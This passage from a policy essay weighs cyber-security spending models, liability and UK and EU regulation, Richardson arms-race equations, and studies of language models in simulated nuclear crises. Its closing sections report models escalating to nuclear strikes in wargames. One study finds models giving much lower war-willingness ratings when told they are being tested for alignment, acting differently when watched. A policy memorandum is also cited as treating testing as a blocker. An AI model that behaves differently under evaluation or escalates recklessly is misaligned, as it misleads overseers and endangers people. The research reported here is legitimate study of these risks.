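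Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found exceptions while keeping the assumption of falling returns. His formula describes a threat that a firm can remove completely for a fixed sum, and the best budget can then approach 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition on how smoothly the returns fall, the share could come arbitrarily close to 100%. For example, if £190 million would end a threat with an expected loss of £200 million, and spending half as much would bring only half the benefit, the firm should pay the full £190 million.

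The limit also doesn't hold for large single purchases. The water company's new system removed £4 million of a £6 million expected loss, so it would still have been worth buying at £3.5 million a year, or 58% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb acknowledged that their result assumes no such fixed costs.

There is little evidence on which formula fits real systems. A second paper by Willemson, *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, discusses a Japanese study by Tanaka and Matsuura that used data on email viruses and favoured the formula in which protection is expensive. The study compared only Gordon and Loeb's two formulas, so another might have fitted better. Willemson concluded that researchers need more data before preferring any of them. The 37% limit therefore holds for certain curves, and nobody has shown that public cyber programmes follow them.

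Gordon and Loeb did not intend the model for national assets or catastrophic losses. It assumes that a firm is indifferent between losing £1 million for certain and a 1% chance of losing £100 million. That is reasonable for a company with many small risks, but not for a country that could lose its electricity supply. A government that wants to avoid very large losses should spend more than the model implies. This is consistent with the argument about tail risk, but the extra money still has to reduce that risk.

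The best level of spending also depends on how long protection lasts. Gordon and Loeb's model covers a single period, as if the firm had to buy all its protection again every year, but software, equipment and trained staff last longer. Krutilla and colleagues allow for gradual wear and find that the best security system is larger than in the original model. For the payments company, suppose capital costs 5% a year and a quarter of the protection wears out annually. The company should then build up £95 million of protection instead of £43 million, which would lower its expected loss to £35 million. After that, maintaining the system would cost £24 million a year. A government that compared each year's budget with that year's danger would miss that spending should be high while it builds its defences and lower afterwards, even if the danger stays the same.

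### Losses to other people

A firm that follows the model counts only its own losses. When a payments company stops working, shops lose sales and customers cannot pay their bills. Economists call such a cost an externality because it falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it. Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou added these losses to the model in 2015.

Their change replaces the firm's own loss with the total loss to society. The 37% limit then applies to this larger total, so the best level of spending can exceed the firm's own expected loss. According to Krutilla and colleagues, this becomes possible once the damage to others is at least 172% of the firm's own loss. The total is then 2.72 times the firm's own loss, and 37% of that total equals the firm's own loss.

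If a breach of the payments company cost other people twice as much as it cost the company, *L* would be £1.2 billion instead of £400 million. The best budget for society would then be about £90 million, but the company would still choose £43 million. This gap is the strongest reason in the model for the state to act, and it may apply widely. According to Krutilla and colleagues, both the 2015 extension and Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, suggest that real breaches often reach the 172% threshold. The extension shows that society should spend more on protection, but not whether taxpayers or the company should provide the extra £47 million.

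Externalities can also make a firm spend too much. Farrow and Szanton allow for attackers who meet a strong defence and turn to someone else. If 40% of the losses that the payments company prevents simply move to other firms, each pound it spends prevents only 60% as much loss for the country as for the company. Leaving aside the harm to customers and shops, the best budget for the country would be £29 million, less than the company would choose for itself. If a subsidy only moved attacks around, every organisation that received it would still report fewer losses. To measure marginal risk reduction properly, a government has to count losses across the whole economy, including at organisations outside the programme.

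### Several catastrophes at once

A programme that passes its own cost-benefit test may still be a mistake if the government is also paying for other large programmes. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show this in *Averting Catastrophes* with an example of two future disasters, each of which would halve consumption. Society can prevent either one by giving up 35% of consumption both now and at the time of the disaster. People would give up to 40% to prevent one disaster, so each project looks worthwhile by itself.

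Martin and Pindyck measure welfare at each date as −1 divided by consumption, so a loss hurts more when people are already poor. Total welfare over the two dates is −5 if society prevents neither disaster, −4.62 if it prevents one and −4.73 if it prevents both, so society does best by preventing only one. After paying to prevent the first disaster, people have 65% of their original consumption left. They would give up at most a third of what remains to prevent the second, which is less than the 35% it costs.

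The general rule works in units of welfare. *B* is the proportional benefit of preventing a disaster and *K* the proportional cost, and society should choose the group of projects with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of all *B*) / (the product of all (1 + *K*))

The costs of preventing several catastrophes multiply, while the benefits only add up. If five possible catastrophes were each worth preventing alone, the best choice might therefore be to prevent just three, and not necessarily the three with the highest benefit-cost ratios.

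It can even be wrong to start with the most attractive project. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, one disaster has a *B* of 1 and a *K* of 0.5, while two others each have a *B* of 0.6 and a *K* of 0.25. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the first, for a value of 1.33. Preventing all three gives 1.37, but preventing the two smaller disasters and accepting the first gives 1.41, the highest value of any choice.

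Martin and Pindyck also applied the rule to rough estimates for seven real dangers: a very deadly virus, a climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. The benefit of preventing each one exceeded the cost, whether they assumed moderate or strong aversion to risk. Under the rule, a society with moderate aversion should prevent five and accept the climate catastrophe and earthquakes. One with strong aversion should prevent the climate catastrophe but accept bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck call the inputs speculative, and the list changes with the assumed aversion to risk, so it should not be used to guide policy. The exercise does show that a ministry cannot set a very large budget by considering only the danger it is responsible for.

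Other dangers can also strengthen the case for acting on a particular one. In the example with two disasters, people would pay up to 40% of consumption to prevent the first, but only 33% if the second did not exist. The second disaster would leave them poorer, so they value protection against the first more highly. However, they cannot pay 40% for each disaster.

These effects matter only when the projects together take a noticeable share of national consumption. They apply to budgets like the 15.8% of GDP in Jones's baseline, especially if a country also spent heavily against pandemics and nuclear war. They hardly apply to the £130 million that Britain gave its Cyber Shield and vulnerability centre, about 0.004% of a year's GDP. For a sum that small, the ordinary cost-benefit test is enough. Significant cyber attacks cost British businesses an estimated £14.7 billion a year, so the money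 would pay for itself if it lowered those losses by 0.9% for one year, or by less if the effect lasted longer.

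## The case for making software makers and large firms pay

A cyber programme can be worth its cost to the country even if the wrong people pay for it. When taxpayers fund repairs to a weak system, the company that built it and the company that runs it keep the money they saved by neglecting security. Some critics of public spending therefore want software makers and large firms to bear most of the cost. They would change the law first and use public money only for what the law cannot achieve.

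### Why firms spend too little, and what a subsidy does

The payments company in the earlier example spends £43 million on protection, although £90 million would be best for the country. The extra £47 million would save the company only £27 million, while shops and customers would gain £53 million.

A government could fill the gap with public money, but the company may respond by spending less. If the state supplies £47 million of protection for free, the company has more than the £43 million it wanted and stops buying its own. Total protection rises by only £4 million, and taxpayers pay for the protection the company would have bought itself.

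A matching grant works better. The company bears a third of the total loss from a breach, so if the state pays two thirds of the cost of protection, the company weighs a third of the costs against a third of the benefits and chooses the full £90 million of protection. But taxpayers then pay £60 million, while the company pays £30 million, less than it spent before the grant.

The law can produce the same protection without a grant, either by setting a minimum standard that requires it or by making the company liable, which means it must compensate the people harmed. A liable company bears the whole loss, so it chooses the £90 million option in its own interest.

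| Arrangement | Company spends | Taxpayers spend | Expected loss to the company | Expected loss to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law and no public money | £43m | £0 | £63m | £126m |
| Free protection from the state | £0 | £47m | £60m | £119m |
| Grant of two thirds | £30m | £60m | £37m | £73m |
| Minimum standard | £90m | £0 | £37m | £73m |
| Full liability | £90m | £0 | £110m | £0 |
| Liability, but the company can pay only £1.5bn | £57m | £0 | £77m | £77m |

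The last row shows that liability gives a company too little reason to protect itself when it cannot pay for all the damage. A breach would cost the company £1 billion and other people £2 billion. A company with £1.5 billion would go bankrupt before it had compensated everyone. Its owners cannot lose more than £1.5 billion, so they protect it as if that were the total damage.

If AI doubles the number of attempted attacks, the level of spending on protection that is best for the country rises from £90 million to £135 million. Without liability, the company raises its own spending only to £69 million, so the shortfall grows to £66 million. With full liability, the company pays for the whole increase, so total spending can grow with the danger while public spending stays the same.

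### Standards, liability, reporting and insurance

The payments company also depends on software that it did not write. If a product used by 1,000 firms has a flaw, the maker can fix it once for all of them. Otherwise each firm would have to work around it, and at £20,000 per firm that would cost £20 million, even if the maker could have fixed the flaw for £1 million.

Software makers have little reason to build secure products if buyers cannot tell them from insecure ones. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reports that the British government acknowledged this problem in its impact assessment for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in 2025 that the industry knows how to build secure products but lacks enough commercial incentive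 to do so.

Minimum standards take effect before an attack, and no victim has to prove who caused the damage. British law, for example, has required basic security in consumer smart devices since 2024. However, a regulator has to choose the right level, and companies have little reason to exceed it. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) warned against reducing cyber defence to "a costly checklist". That is a fair objection to rules that require particular products or paperwork, but a weaker one to a duty to fix known flaws.

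Liability leaves the choice of measures to the company, which usually knows its systems better than a regulator does. But courts must then decide whether a maker was careless, and American proposals stalled for years over how to define the standard of care. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) contrasted the Biden administration's 2023 strategy, which sought to shift liability to software providers, with the 2026 strategy, which mostly announces high-level priorities. Strict liability avoids the dispute about care because the maker pays for damage from a defect even if it was careful. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services, argues that such measures would stifle innovation. Its members have a financial interest in this argument because they would pay much of the compensation, but small developers could find the legal risk hard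 to bear.

Mandatory reporting costs less than either and gives authorities evidence about which products fail. It does not require anyone to fix them, and buyers learn nothing from reports that stay confidential.

Insurance can reward good security if insurers charge badly protected firms more. But an ordinary policy mainly covers the firm's own losses, so the payments company's premium would reflect its £63 million loss and leave out most of the £126 million that falls on others. The premium would reflect the harm to others only if the company were liable for it. Compulsory liability insurance would also help where damages would bankrupt the company, because the insurer would owe what the company could not pay and would set the premium accordingly. Insurers would have to check each firm's defences, since a firm whose premium stayed the same whatever it did could neglect them without paying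 more for insurance.

### Britain's National Cyber Action Plan

Britain has so far relied mainly on persuasion. The Cabinet Office's *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026), published on 9 December, is a good test of the case for law because the government accepts much of the diagnosis behind that case. Martin's *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* reports the government as saying that the pace has changed but the fundamentals of good cyber security have not, and that too many organisations act only after an incident. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, blamed "chronic vulnerabilities" that AI is now exposing.

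Most of the remedies for businesses are voluntary. The government wants every business to rehearse its recovery plans and join Early Warning, a free NCSC service that alerts organisations to threats and weaknesses. It also wants larger companies to:

- make cyber risk a priority for the board
- require suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic security controls
- buy cyber insurance
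- retain a firm that can respond to incidents

This advice may help a company that has misjudged its own risk, but not one like the payments company, which has judged its own risk correctly and ignores the losses of others.

The government's firmest measure will ban the public sector and selected operators of critical infrastructure from making ransomware payments. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The ban directly addresses an externality, because a victim who pays may recover its data but also funds attacks on others. Most private companies will still be allowed to pay, so criminals may target them instead.

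The Home Office had consulted in January 2025 on such a ban, mandatory incident reporting and a wider regime for preventing payments. The Cabinet Office now promises mandatory ransomware reporting for medium and large businesses. Martin, who saw a version of the plan, reported that ministers had scaled back the reporting requirements and that the plan contained no new legal obligations beyond the payment ban.

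The government has promised only a 2027 consultation on liability. It has not said whether it is considering lawsuits by victims, statutory duties for makers, or both. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, is already consulting on whether the Consumer Protection Act 1987 should treat software and AI systems as products. That change alone would not make software makers pay for most cyber losses, because the Act currently covers death, injury and damage to private property, not a factory's lost production or a shop's lost sales.

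The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would regulate data centres and some companies that manage other firms' computer systems, but it places no obligations on software developers. In November 2025 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee urged ministers to make the NCSC's voluntary code for software security binding, with penalties. The government still relies on the voluntary code, which companies including Cisco, Sage and Santander promote as ambassadors, according to *Cyber action plan aims to bolster resilience of public services* from the trade association ADS.

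Ministers say they "will not hesitate to intervene further" if voluntary measures fail, but they have not said how they will judge failure. A company that doubts they will intervene can wait, but a stated target, such as the share of large firms that must meet a standard by a certain date, would make waiting riskier.

### The Cyber Resilience Pledge

Large firms responded weakly to an earlier appeal. In October 2025 ministers wrote to the chair and chief executive of every company in the FTSE 350, the 350 largest companies listed in London. When the government launched its Cyber Resilience Pledge the following July, fewer than 15 of those companies, or at most 4%, had signed. The Record's *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms* reported 70 founding signatories in all. Twenty were strategic suppliers to the government, which had invited them separately and would not say whether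 signing affected their chances of winning contracts.

The UK government's *Cyber Resilience Pledge declaration* (2026) sets out modest commitments that nobody enforces. Signatories agree to register for Early Warning within a month, join a tool for checking suppliers' certificates within two months, and train their board members within three. Joining the tool is a first step towards requiring Cyber Essentials in their supply chains.

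Companies that have not signed the pledge may still be secure. Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, thought few companies had signed, but he expected most FTSE 350 companies to meet an equivalent standard already, many through certificates that require more controls. The signatories include small security consultancies that sell the kind of help the pledge recommends. Marks & Spencer signed after an attack that cost it hundreds of millions of pounds. SC Media's *UK government launches Cyber Resilience Pledge with M&S and Capita signing up* (2026) noted that Jaguar Land Rover, where an attack cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, had not signed.

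Take-up of the pledge is therefore weak evidence of how secure large firms are. But most of them did not publicly commit even to cheap measures after ministers wrote to them personally. MacColl suggested that the pledge might be a step towards regulation, since British cyber policy often moves from consultation to a voluntary code or pledge and then to law, and low take-up gives ministers a reason to legislate.

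### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has already imposed duties on makers of hardware and software sold in the EU. Its Cyber Resilience Act entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages. Rules for the bodies that assess products took effect on 11 June 2026, and reporting duties on 11 September 2026. The Act applies in full from 11 December 2027, including its security requirements for new products, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

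Manufacturers must now report severe incidents and any flaw that attackers are exploiting. They have 24 hours from learning of the problem to send an early warning and 72 hours to send an initial assessment, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) by ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. A final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to ENISA and national response teams, which can warn others. In *Get Ready* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects the duty to increase pressure on companies to fix flaws and tell customers about them, though it is too early to measure any effect.

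Regulators will be able to fine makers of insecure products up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a maker with a turnover of €2 billion, the limit is €50 million, even if a flaw costs its customers €1 billion. Fines go to the state rather than the victims. Separate EU rules on product liability, which member states had to adopt by December 2026, extend strict liability to defects in software, including those caused by missing security updates.

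The Act will do least for old systems. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, products that reach the market before 11 December 2027 are generally exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later. Their makers must still report exploited flaws they learn of, even after support ends, but they have to handle vulnerabilities only during the support period. The water company in the first example would therefore still have to pay to replace its legacy system.

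British customers may benefit anyway, because a maker that sells the same product in both markets has to meet the EU's requirements. Martin reported that officials are expected to keep any British rules compatible with the EU's, to spare businesses the cost of complying with both.

### Where public money is still needed

Governments own many of the weak systems. In January 2026 the British government admitted that its approach to securing its own computers had failed, and its *Government Cyber Action Plan* set aside more than £210 million for a central unit to improve their security. Fining a public hospital would only move public money around and leave the hospital less to spend on fixing its systems. Public spending on these systems is consistent with making owners pay, because the state is the owner. The government has been slower to accept legal duties. According to a comment in RUSI's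 *UK government admits years of cyber policy have failed, announces reset* (2026), most of the public sector falls outside the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, whereas the EU's equivalent directive, NIS2, includes it.

Information about threats is a public good because once someone has identified an attacker's method, every organisation can use the warning without leaving less for the others. A company that pays for the research gets only part of the benefit, so companies do too little of it. Liability can make this worse if a company fears that what it shares will become evidence against it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American organisation, notes that a 2015 US law protects companies from liability when they share such information. The state has good reason to fund warnings, though the owners of the systems should still pay for the repairs. The new British vulnerability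 centre could qualify for state funding on these grounds, but the NCSC already scans for exposed systems, and the government has not explained what the centre will add.

Small firms often cannot afford specialists, and a large fine could close them. Secure products help them most because they get the protection without managing it. Grants or free advice can meet some of their remaining needs. The government put £90 million into cyber resilience in 2026, and SC Media UK's *Cyber Resilience Pledge* discussed this money as possible help for small and medium-sized firms. The government estimates that an average significant attack costs almost £195,000, so the spending would pay for itself if it prevented about 460 of them. The case for helping small firms does not justify public spending on basic security at a FTSE 350 company.

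A company also cannot deter a hostile state. It can fix known flaws, which would stop most attacks, but it cannot lawfully retaliate, impose sanctions or arrest anyone. Intelligence, policing and military cyber operations therefore remain public tasks. A company that took reasonable precautions should not be liable, because making it pay for attacks it could not have prevented creates no useful incentive.

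The most practical objection to putting law first is delay. Parliament is still debating the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and The Record does not expect enforcement until 2028. Laws can also stall after they are agreed. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) reported in July that the European Commission had referred four countries to the EU's court for failing to write NIS2 into national law. Attacks will continue in the meantime, so temporary public help for essential services can be justified. To avoid a lasting subsidy, the government could set an end date or recover the cost from the operators.

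The Cyber Shield needs such a condition. Its AI agents are meant to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical national infrastructure. The state should pay for the work on its own networks, but free repairs for a profitable infrastructure company would save its shareholders money by covering work that the law could require the company to fund.

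## Does matching rivals' military AI spending make a state safer?

Only governments can pay for armed forces, so the military dispute is about how much to spend. A common answer is to match any increase in a rival's spending on military AI. The budget models in the earlier sections cannot test this rule, because they assume that spending can only reduce the danger. But a rival government can see what its neighbour is buying and buy more itself, so military spending can add to the danger that prompted it.

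Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, suggest targets, steer drones and compare plans. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment…*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) reports that militaries increasingly adapt commercial large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for intelligence analysis, command and targeting. By 2025 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had signed deals with the US defence department.

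### The case for matching

Supporters of matching start from deterrence, which means persuading a rival that it would lose more than it gained by attacking. Suppose a government values an island at £100 billion and expects a war over it to cost £80 billion. With a 70% chance of winning, its expected gain is £70 billion, which is less than the cost of the war. If AI raises the chance of winning to 90%, the expected gain rises to £90 billion and attacking becomes worthwhile. A defender that buys comparable AI and brings the chance back down to 70% has prevented the war.

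An opinion article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, defends an extreme version of this view. It argues that arms races do not cause wars and that every war after a build-up happened because the side that was attacked was weak. It also argues that the United States and its allies will tempt China to seize Taiwan or its outlying islands if they arm too cautiously.

Falling behind may also do a state far more harm than overspending, because it could lose a war rather than just waste money. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the US defence department, relies on this argument in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a memorandum of 9 January. The memorandum describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and orders seven projects, each with a first demonstration due within six months. One is to develop AI agents for decisions "from campaign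 planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Another is to turn intelligence into weapons within hours. Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

The memorandum requires the armed forces to build on a lead they already have, which goes beyond parity. Two rivals cannot both be ahead, which matters once the rival's reaction is taken into account.

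Supporters take their main examples from the war in Ukraine. According to Bego, the war convinced many military planners that success depends on a country's commercial technology companies as well as its arms makers. Ukraine uses large numbers of cheap, disposable drones, tests new systems at the front and changes them quickly. Several reports found that its AI and drone systems routinely outperform those of Western companies, and in 2026 Ukrainian specialists went to help Gulf states and the US military defend against Iranian drones. These examples support buying and adapting AI quickly more than they support matching a rival's budget, because Ukraine earned its reputation with cheap equipment and constant testing against a larger enemy.

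Bego adds the economic argument that today's military spending could help to create AI industries in smaller countries, as Cold War defence contracts helped to create Silicon Valley. Bego calls the paper's projections speculative, and even a real industrial benefit would not show that a country had become safer.

### The case for restraint

Critics of matching reply that a rival can see a state's weapons but not its intentions. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, so it arms too. Earlier research summarised in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) suggests this is most dangerous when attacking is easier than defending. Neighbours are then more likely to read a defensive build-up as a threat, and even a state that wants no territory may strike first out of fear. AI could worsen the problem because much of it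 is software. A drone swarm that guards a border can also be used to attack across it, and outsiders cannot see when an update changes what the swarm does.

Haste is another danger of racing. The January memorandum lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. It also tells officials to treat slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't fully do what their users intend. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, later said the department treats barriers in testing as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

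Some of those barriers may be slow paperwork that protects nobody. But the memorandum requires monthly figures on deployment speed and none on accidents or near misses, so the department could lower its standards without noticing the effect. Bego sees a similar risk in governments and AI companies' growing dependence on each other, which could push both to remove safeguards and rush out harmful systems.

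Arms control offers the same relative strength for less money. If two rivals each spend £50 billion a year and agree to cut that to £30 billion, the balance between them stays the same and each saves £20 billion. But it is difficult to check that the other side complies. Inspectors can count missiles, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) acknowledges that no method exists for verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Two states could sign an agreement and still rely on models that push them towards breaking it. Limits on how a model behaves are therefore less realistic than limits on things inspectors can see, such as the number of armed drones or the presence of a human in the launch procedure.

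### Richardson's arms race equations

Whether matching provokes a rival depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to describe such reactions mathematically while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

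The variables *x* and *y* are the arms levels of two states, which the examples below measure as yearly spending on military AI. The left side of each equation is the rate at which each state's level changes. The term *ky* is the first state's reaction to its rival's arms. The term *ax* represents fatigue, the burden of a large arsenal that discourages further growth. The constant *g* represents grievance, a pressure to arm even if the rival had no weapons. For the second state, *l*, *b* and *h* correspond to *k*, *a* and *g*.

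Spending settles when both rates of change are zero. Solving the two equations for that case gives

x = (kh + bg)/(ab − kl)

y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl)

If both grievances are positive, these levels make sense only when fatigue outweighs reaction (*ab* is greater than *kl*). If *kl* is greater, each increase provokes a larger one in return and spending grows without limit.

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.5 and both grievances are £10 billion. Each state then wants to spend £20 billion plus *k*/*a* pounds for every pound its rival spends, and each year it closes half the gap between its actual and desired spending. The table shows what each state spends, calculated in yearly steps, if both start at £20 billion.

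| Year | Each adds 60p per rival pound (*k* = *l* = 0.3) | Each adds £1 per rival pound (*k* = *l* = 0.5) | Each adds £1.20 per rival pound (*k* = *l* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £20bn | £20bn | £20bn |
| 1 | £26bn | £30bn | £32bn |
| 5 | £40bn | £70bn | £93bn |
| 10 | £47bn | £120bn | £211bn |
| 20 | £50bn | £220bn | £707bn |
| *ab* and *kl* | 0.25 and 0.09 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.36 |

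In the first case, spending settles at £50 billion. With pound-for-pound matching, it never settles, because each state wants to match its rival's spending and add £20 billion. If both states want a lead, the increases get larger every year. Britain had such an aim before the First World War, when it wanted a fleet as large as the next two navies combined.

The model also shows how much of a state's spending increase its rival cancels out. In the stable case, if the first state's grievance rises from £10 billion to £14 billion, its spending eventually rises by £12.5 billion, to £62.5 billion. The rival adds £7.5 billion in response, so the first state has paid £12.5 billion for a lead of £5 billion.

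One state can stop a runaway race by restraining its own spending, but it ends up spending less than its rival. If the first state adds £1.20 for each rival pound but the second adds only 60p, *kl* is 0.18 and spending settles at £157 billion for the first state and £114 billion for the second. Supporters of matching would say the £43 billion gap invites attack. Critics would point out that both states spend far less than they would after 20 years of runaway growth.

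Military spending that would level off between two rivals can keep rising when there are three. If each state adds 60p for every pound a rival spends, any two of the three would settle at £50 billion. But if each state reacts to both of the others, it adds £1.20 for every pound that they each spend, and spending rises without limit. This is a reason to be cautious about applying two-state reasoning to the United States, China and Russia.

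### What the equations leave out

Richardson said that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The governments in his model have no budget limit, do not plan ahead and cannot negotiate. The model also leaves out war. Richardson suggested that runaway growth could lead to war, but Smith notes that it could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead. Spending does not measure what a state's forces can do, which matters when cheap drones can outperform expensive ones.

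Governments may also arm for domestic reasons, such as pressure from the arms industry or rivalry between the armed services. Smith cites Senghaas, who considered it highly dubious that states arm in reaction to each other and traced arms policy to each country's internal priorities. Much of the argument about matching depends on whether rivals do react. If a rival would build the same weapons anyway, a state gains nothing by holding back and does not provoke the rival by matching it. If the rival is reacting, restraint by either side makes it easier for the other to hold back too.

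Data on past spending have not settled the question. Richardson thought the exponential growth of military budgets between 1908 and 1914 supported his model, but purely domestic causes could produce the same growth. Smith concludes there is limited evidence for stable equations of this kind. Military spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit them from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

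### Did past arms races lead to war?

Disputes between major states have led to war more often when the two sides were in an arms race. By one common index, 14 of 53 disputes with an arms race (26%) led to war, compared with 17 of 204 (8%) without one. In a smaller set of 86 disputes, the figures were 3 of 13 and 9 of 73, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both sets, most disputes with an arms race did not lead to war, and most of the wars that did occur were between states that were not in an arms race.

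Those figures cannot show that arms races caused the wars. States that expect to fight have good reason to arm, so an arms race may be a symptom of hostility. The samples also include only disputes that had already begun, so they leave out cases where a build-up deterred a rival from starting one. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison made this objection to earlier studies in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), and said those studies could not separate deterrence from escalation.

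*Military Spending and War*, a working paper from America's National Bureau of Economic Research, combines 75 years of data on armed conflicts and defence spending across countries, rather than starting from disputes. Increases in military spending had no effect on the risk of conflict in the short run and produced a small, lasting decline in the long run. This is evidence against the strongest form of the critics' argument, but higher spending also greatly increased battlefield casualties.

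A small fall in the probability of war can therefore coincide with a rise in expected deaths. Suppose more spending cuts the yearly chance of a war from 1% to 0.9% but raises the deaths it would cause from 100,000 to 130,000. Expected deaths rise from 1,000 a year to 1,170. Whether real build-ups have this result depends on the size of both effects. The study covers military spending in general, and AI might change either effect, for example by making attacks more accurate or speeding up decisions.

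None of this supports either the claim in War on the Rocks that arms races never cause war or the claim that they usually do.

### What AI has achieved in combat

Russia and Ukraine both use AI to steer drones and support decisions, but Bego warns against overstating how autonomous these systems are. In drones, AI mainly helps the pilot lock on to a target and keeps the drone on course when the enemy jams its radio link. Israel has one of the most AI-dependent military and intelligence systems in the world.

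This shows that armed forces use AI and value it, but not how many more targets they hit with it, how many of their soldiers survive or how many more civilians die. Bego excludes battlefield usefulness from the paper's scope. A proper test would compare similar drones with and without AI guidance, against the same jamming, and continue after the enemy had adapted. Foreign demand for Ukrainian expertise is a good sign but an indirect one, because buyers may be paying for pilots' experience as much as for software.

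A rival's spending is a weak basis for any budget because the effects of military AI spending have not been measured. A government that sees a rival spend £1 billion on military AI does not know whether the money created a large new threat or was wasted.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have measured what language models choose when they play or advise national leaders, which is a narrower question than whether matching rivals' spending makes a state safer. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since replaced by newer models, play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The games lasted 329 turns in total.

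The models escalated readily. Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear strikes in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. None chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. The opponent backed down after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats or strikes. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every match against the other models despite having the larger nuclear arsenal, because they had come to predict that it would not use those weapons. With a deadline, it escalated sharply and won 75% of its games. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

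These results fit poorly with a simple theory of deterrence, where a larger arsenal and a credible threat make the other side retreat. But the players were programs in a contest that always produced a winner. Human leaders have voters, families and memories of earlier crises, and may value survival more than a game can represent.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use with a different design. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers. The models recommended threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

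Part of the gap between the two experiments exists because Payne's tournament counted nuclear use per game, while the other experiment counted it per answer. Games in the tournament lasted about 16 turns, so a leader with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them in about 28% of games. That is still well below the tournament's 64% to 86%, so the history of a crisis and the pressure to win probably matter too.

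Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' advice was unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. Nuclear recommendations averaged 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States, although some of the difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines. The experiment used multiple-choice questions and had no human experts for comparison, so it cannot show whether the models are more aggressive than the officials they might advise.

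In Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), models decided the last round of a conflict between two invented countries, and only the language of the prompt varied. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Only one of the two countries had nuclear weapons, so the experiment tests restraint without the threat of nuclear retaliation.

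A model's behaviour in a test may also differ from its behaviour in use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each model saw 32 combinations of facts, such as a high or low chance of success and many or few civilian victims. In half of the 12,800 judgments, Chupilkin added a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. The average rating was 20.7 without that sentence and 7.3 with it. Ratings fell for all 20 models, mainly because they gave less weight to the chance of success and to public support for the war. An army that tells a model it is being tested could therefore buy one that is more aggressive in use than its test results suggest.

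Simple changes can reduce some of this aggression. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated an earlier wargame in which a small model, Mistral-7B, played eight nations for 14 simulated days. A short instruction to think about de-escalation before acting lowered the average escalation score by 57%. Turning down the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, lowered the score by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

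That conclusion is too strong for an experiment with one small model and ten runs per setting. The experiment also did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, and an adviser that always avoids escalation might fail to deter anyone. It does show that a short instruction can sometimes achieve something that a large budget might not.

### Three dangers that need different budgets

A rule that ties military AI spending to "the danger from AI" combines three problems that need different responses: an enemy's AI, accidents with a state's own systems, and escalation between the two sides.

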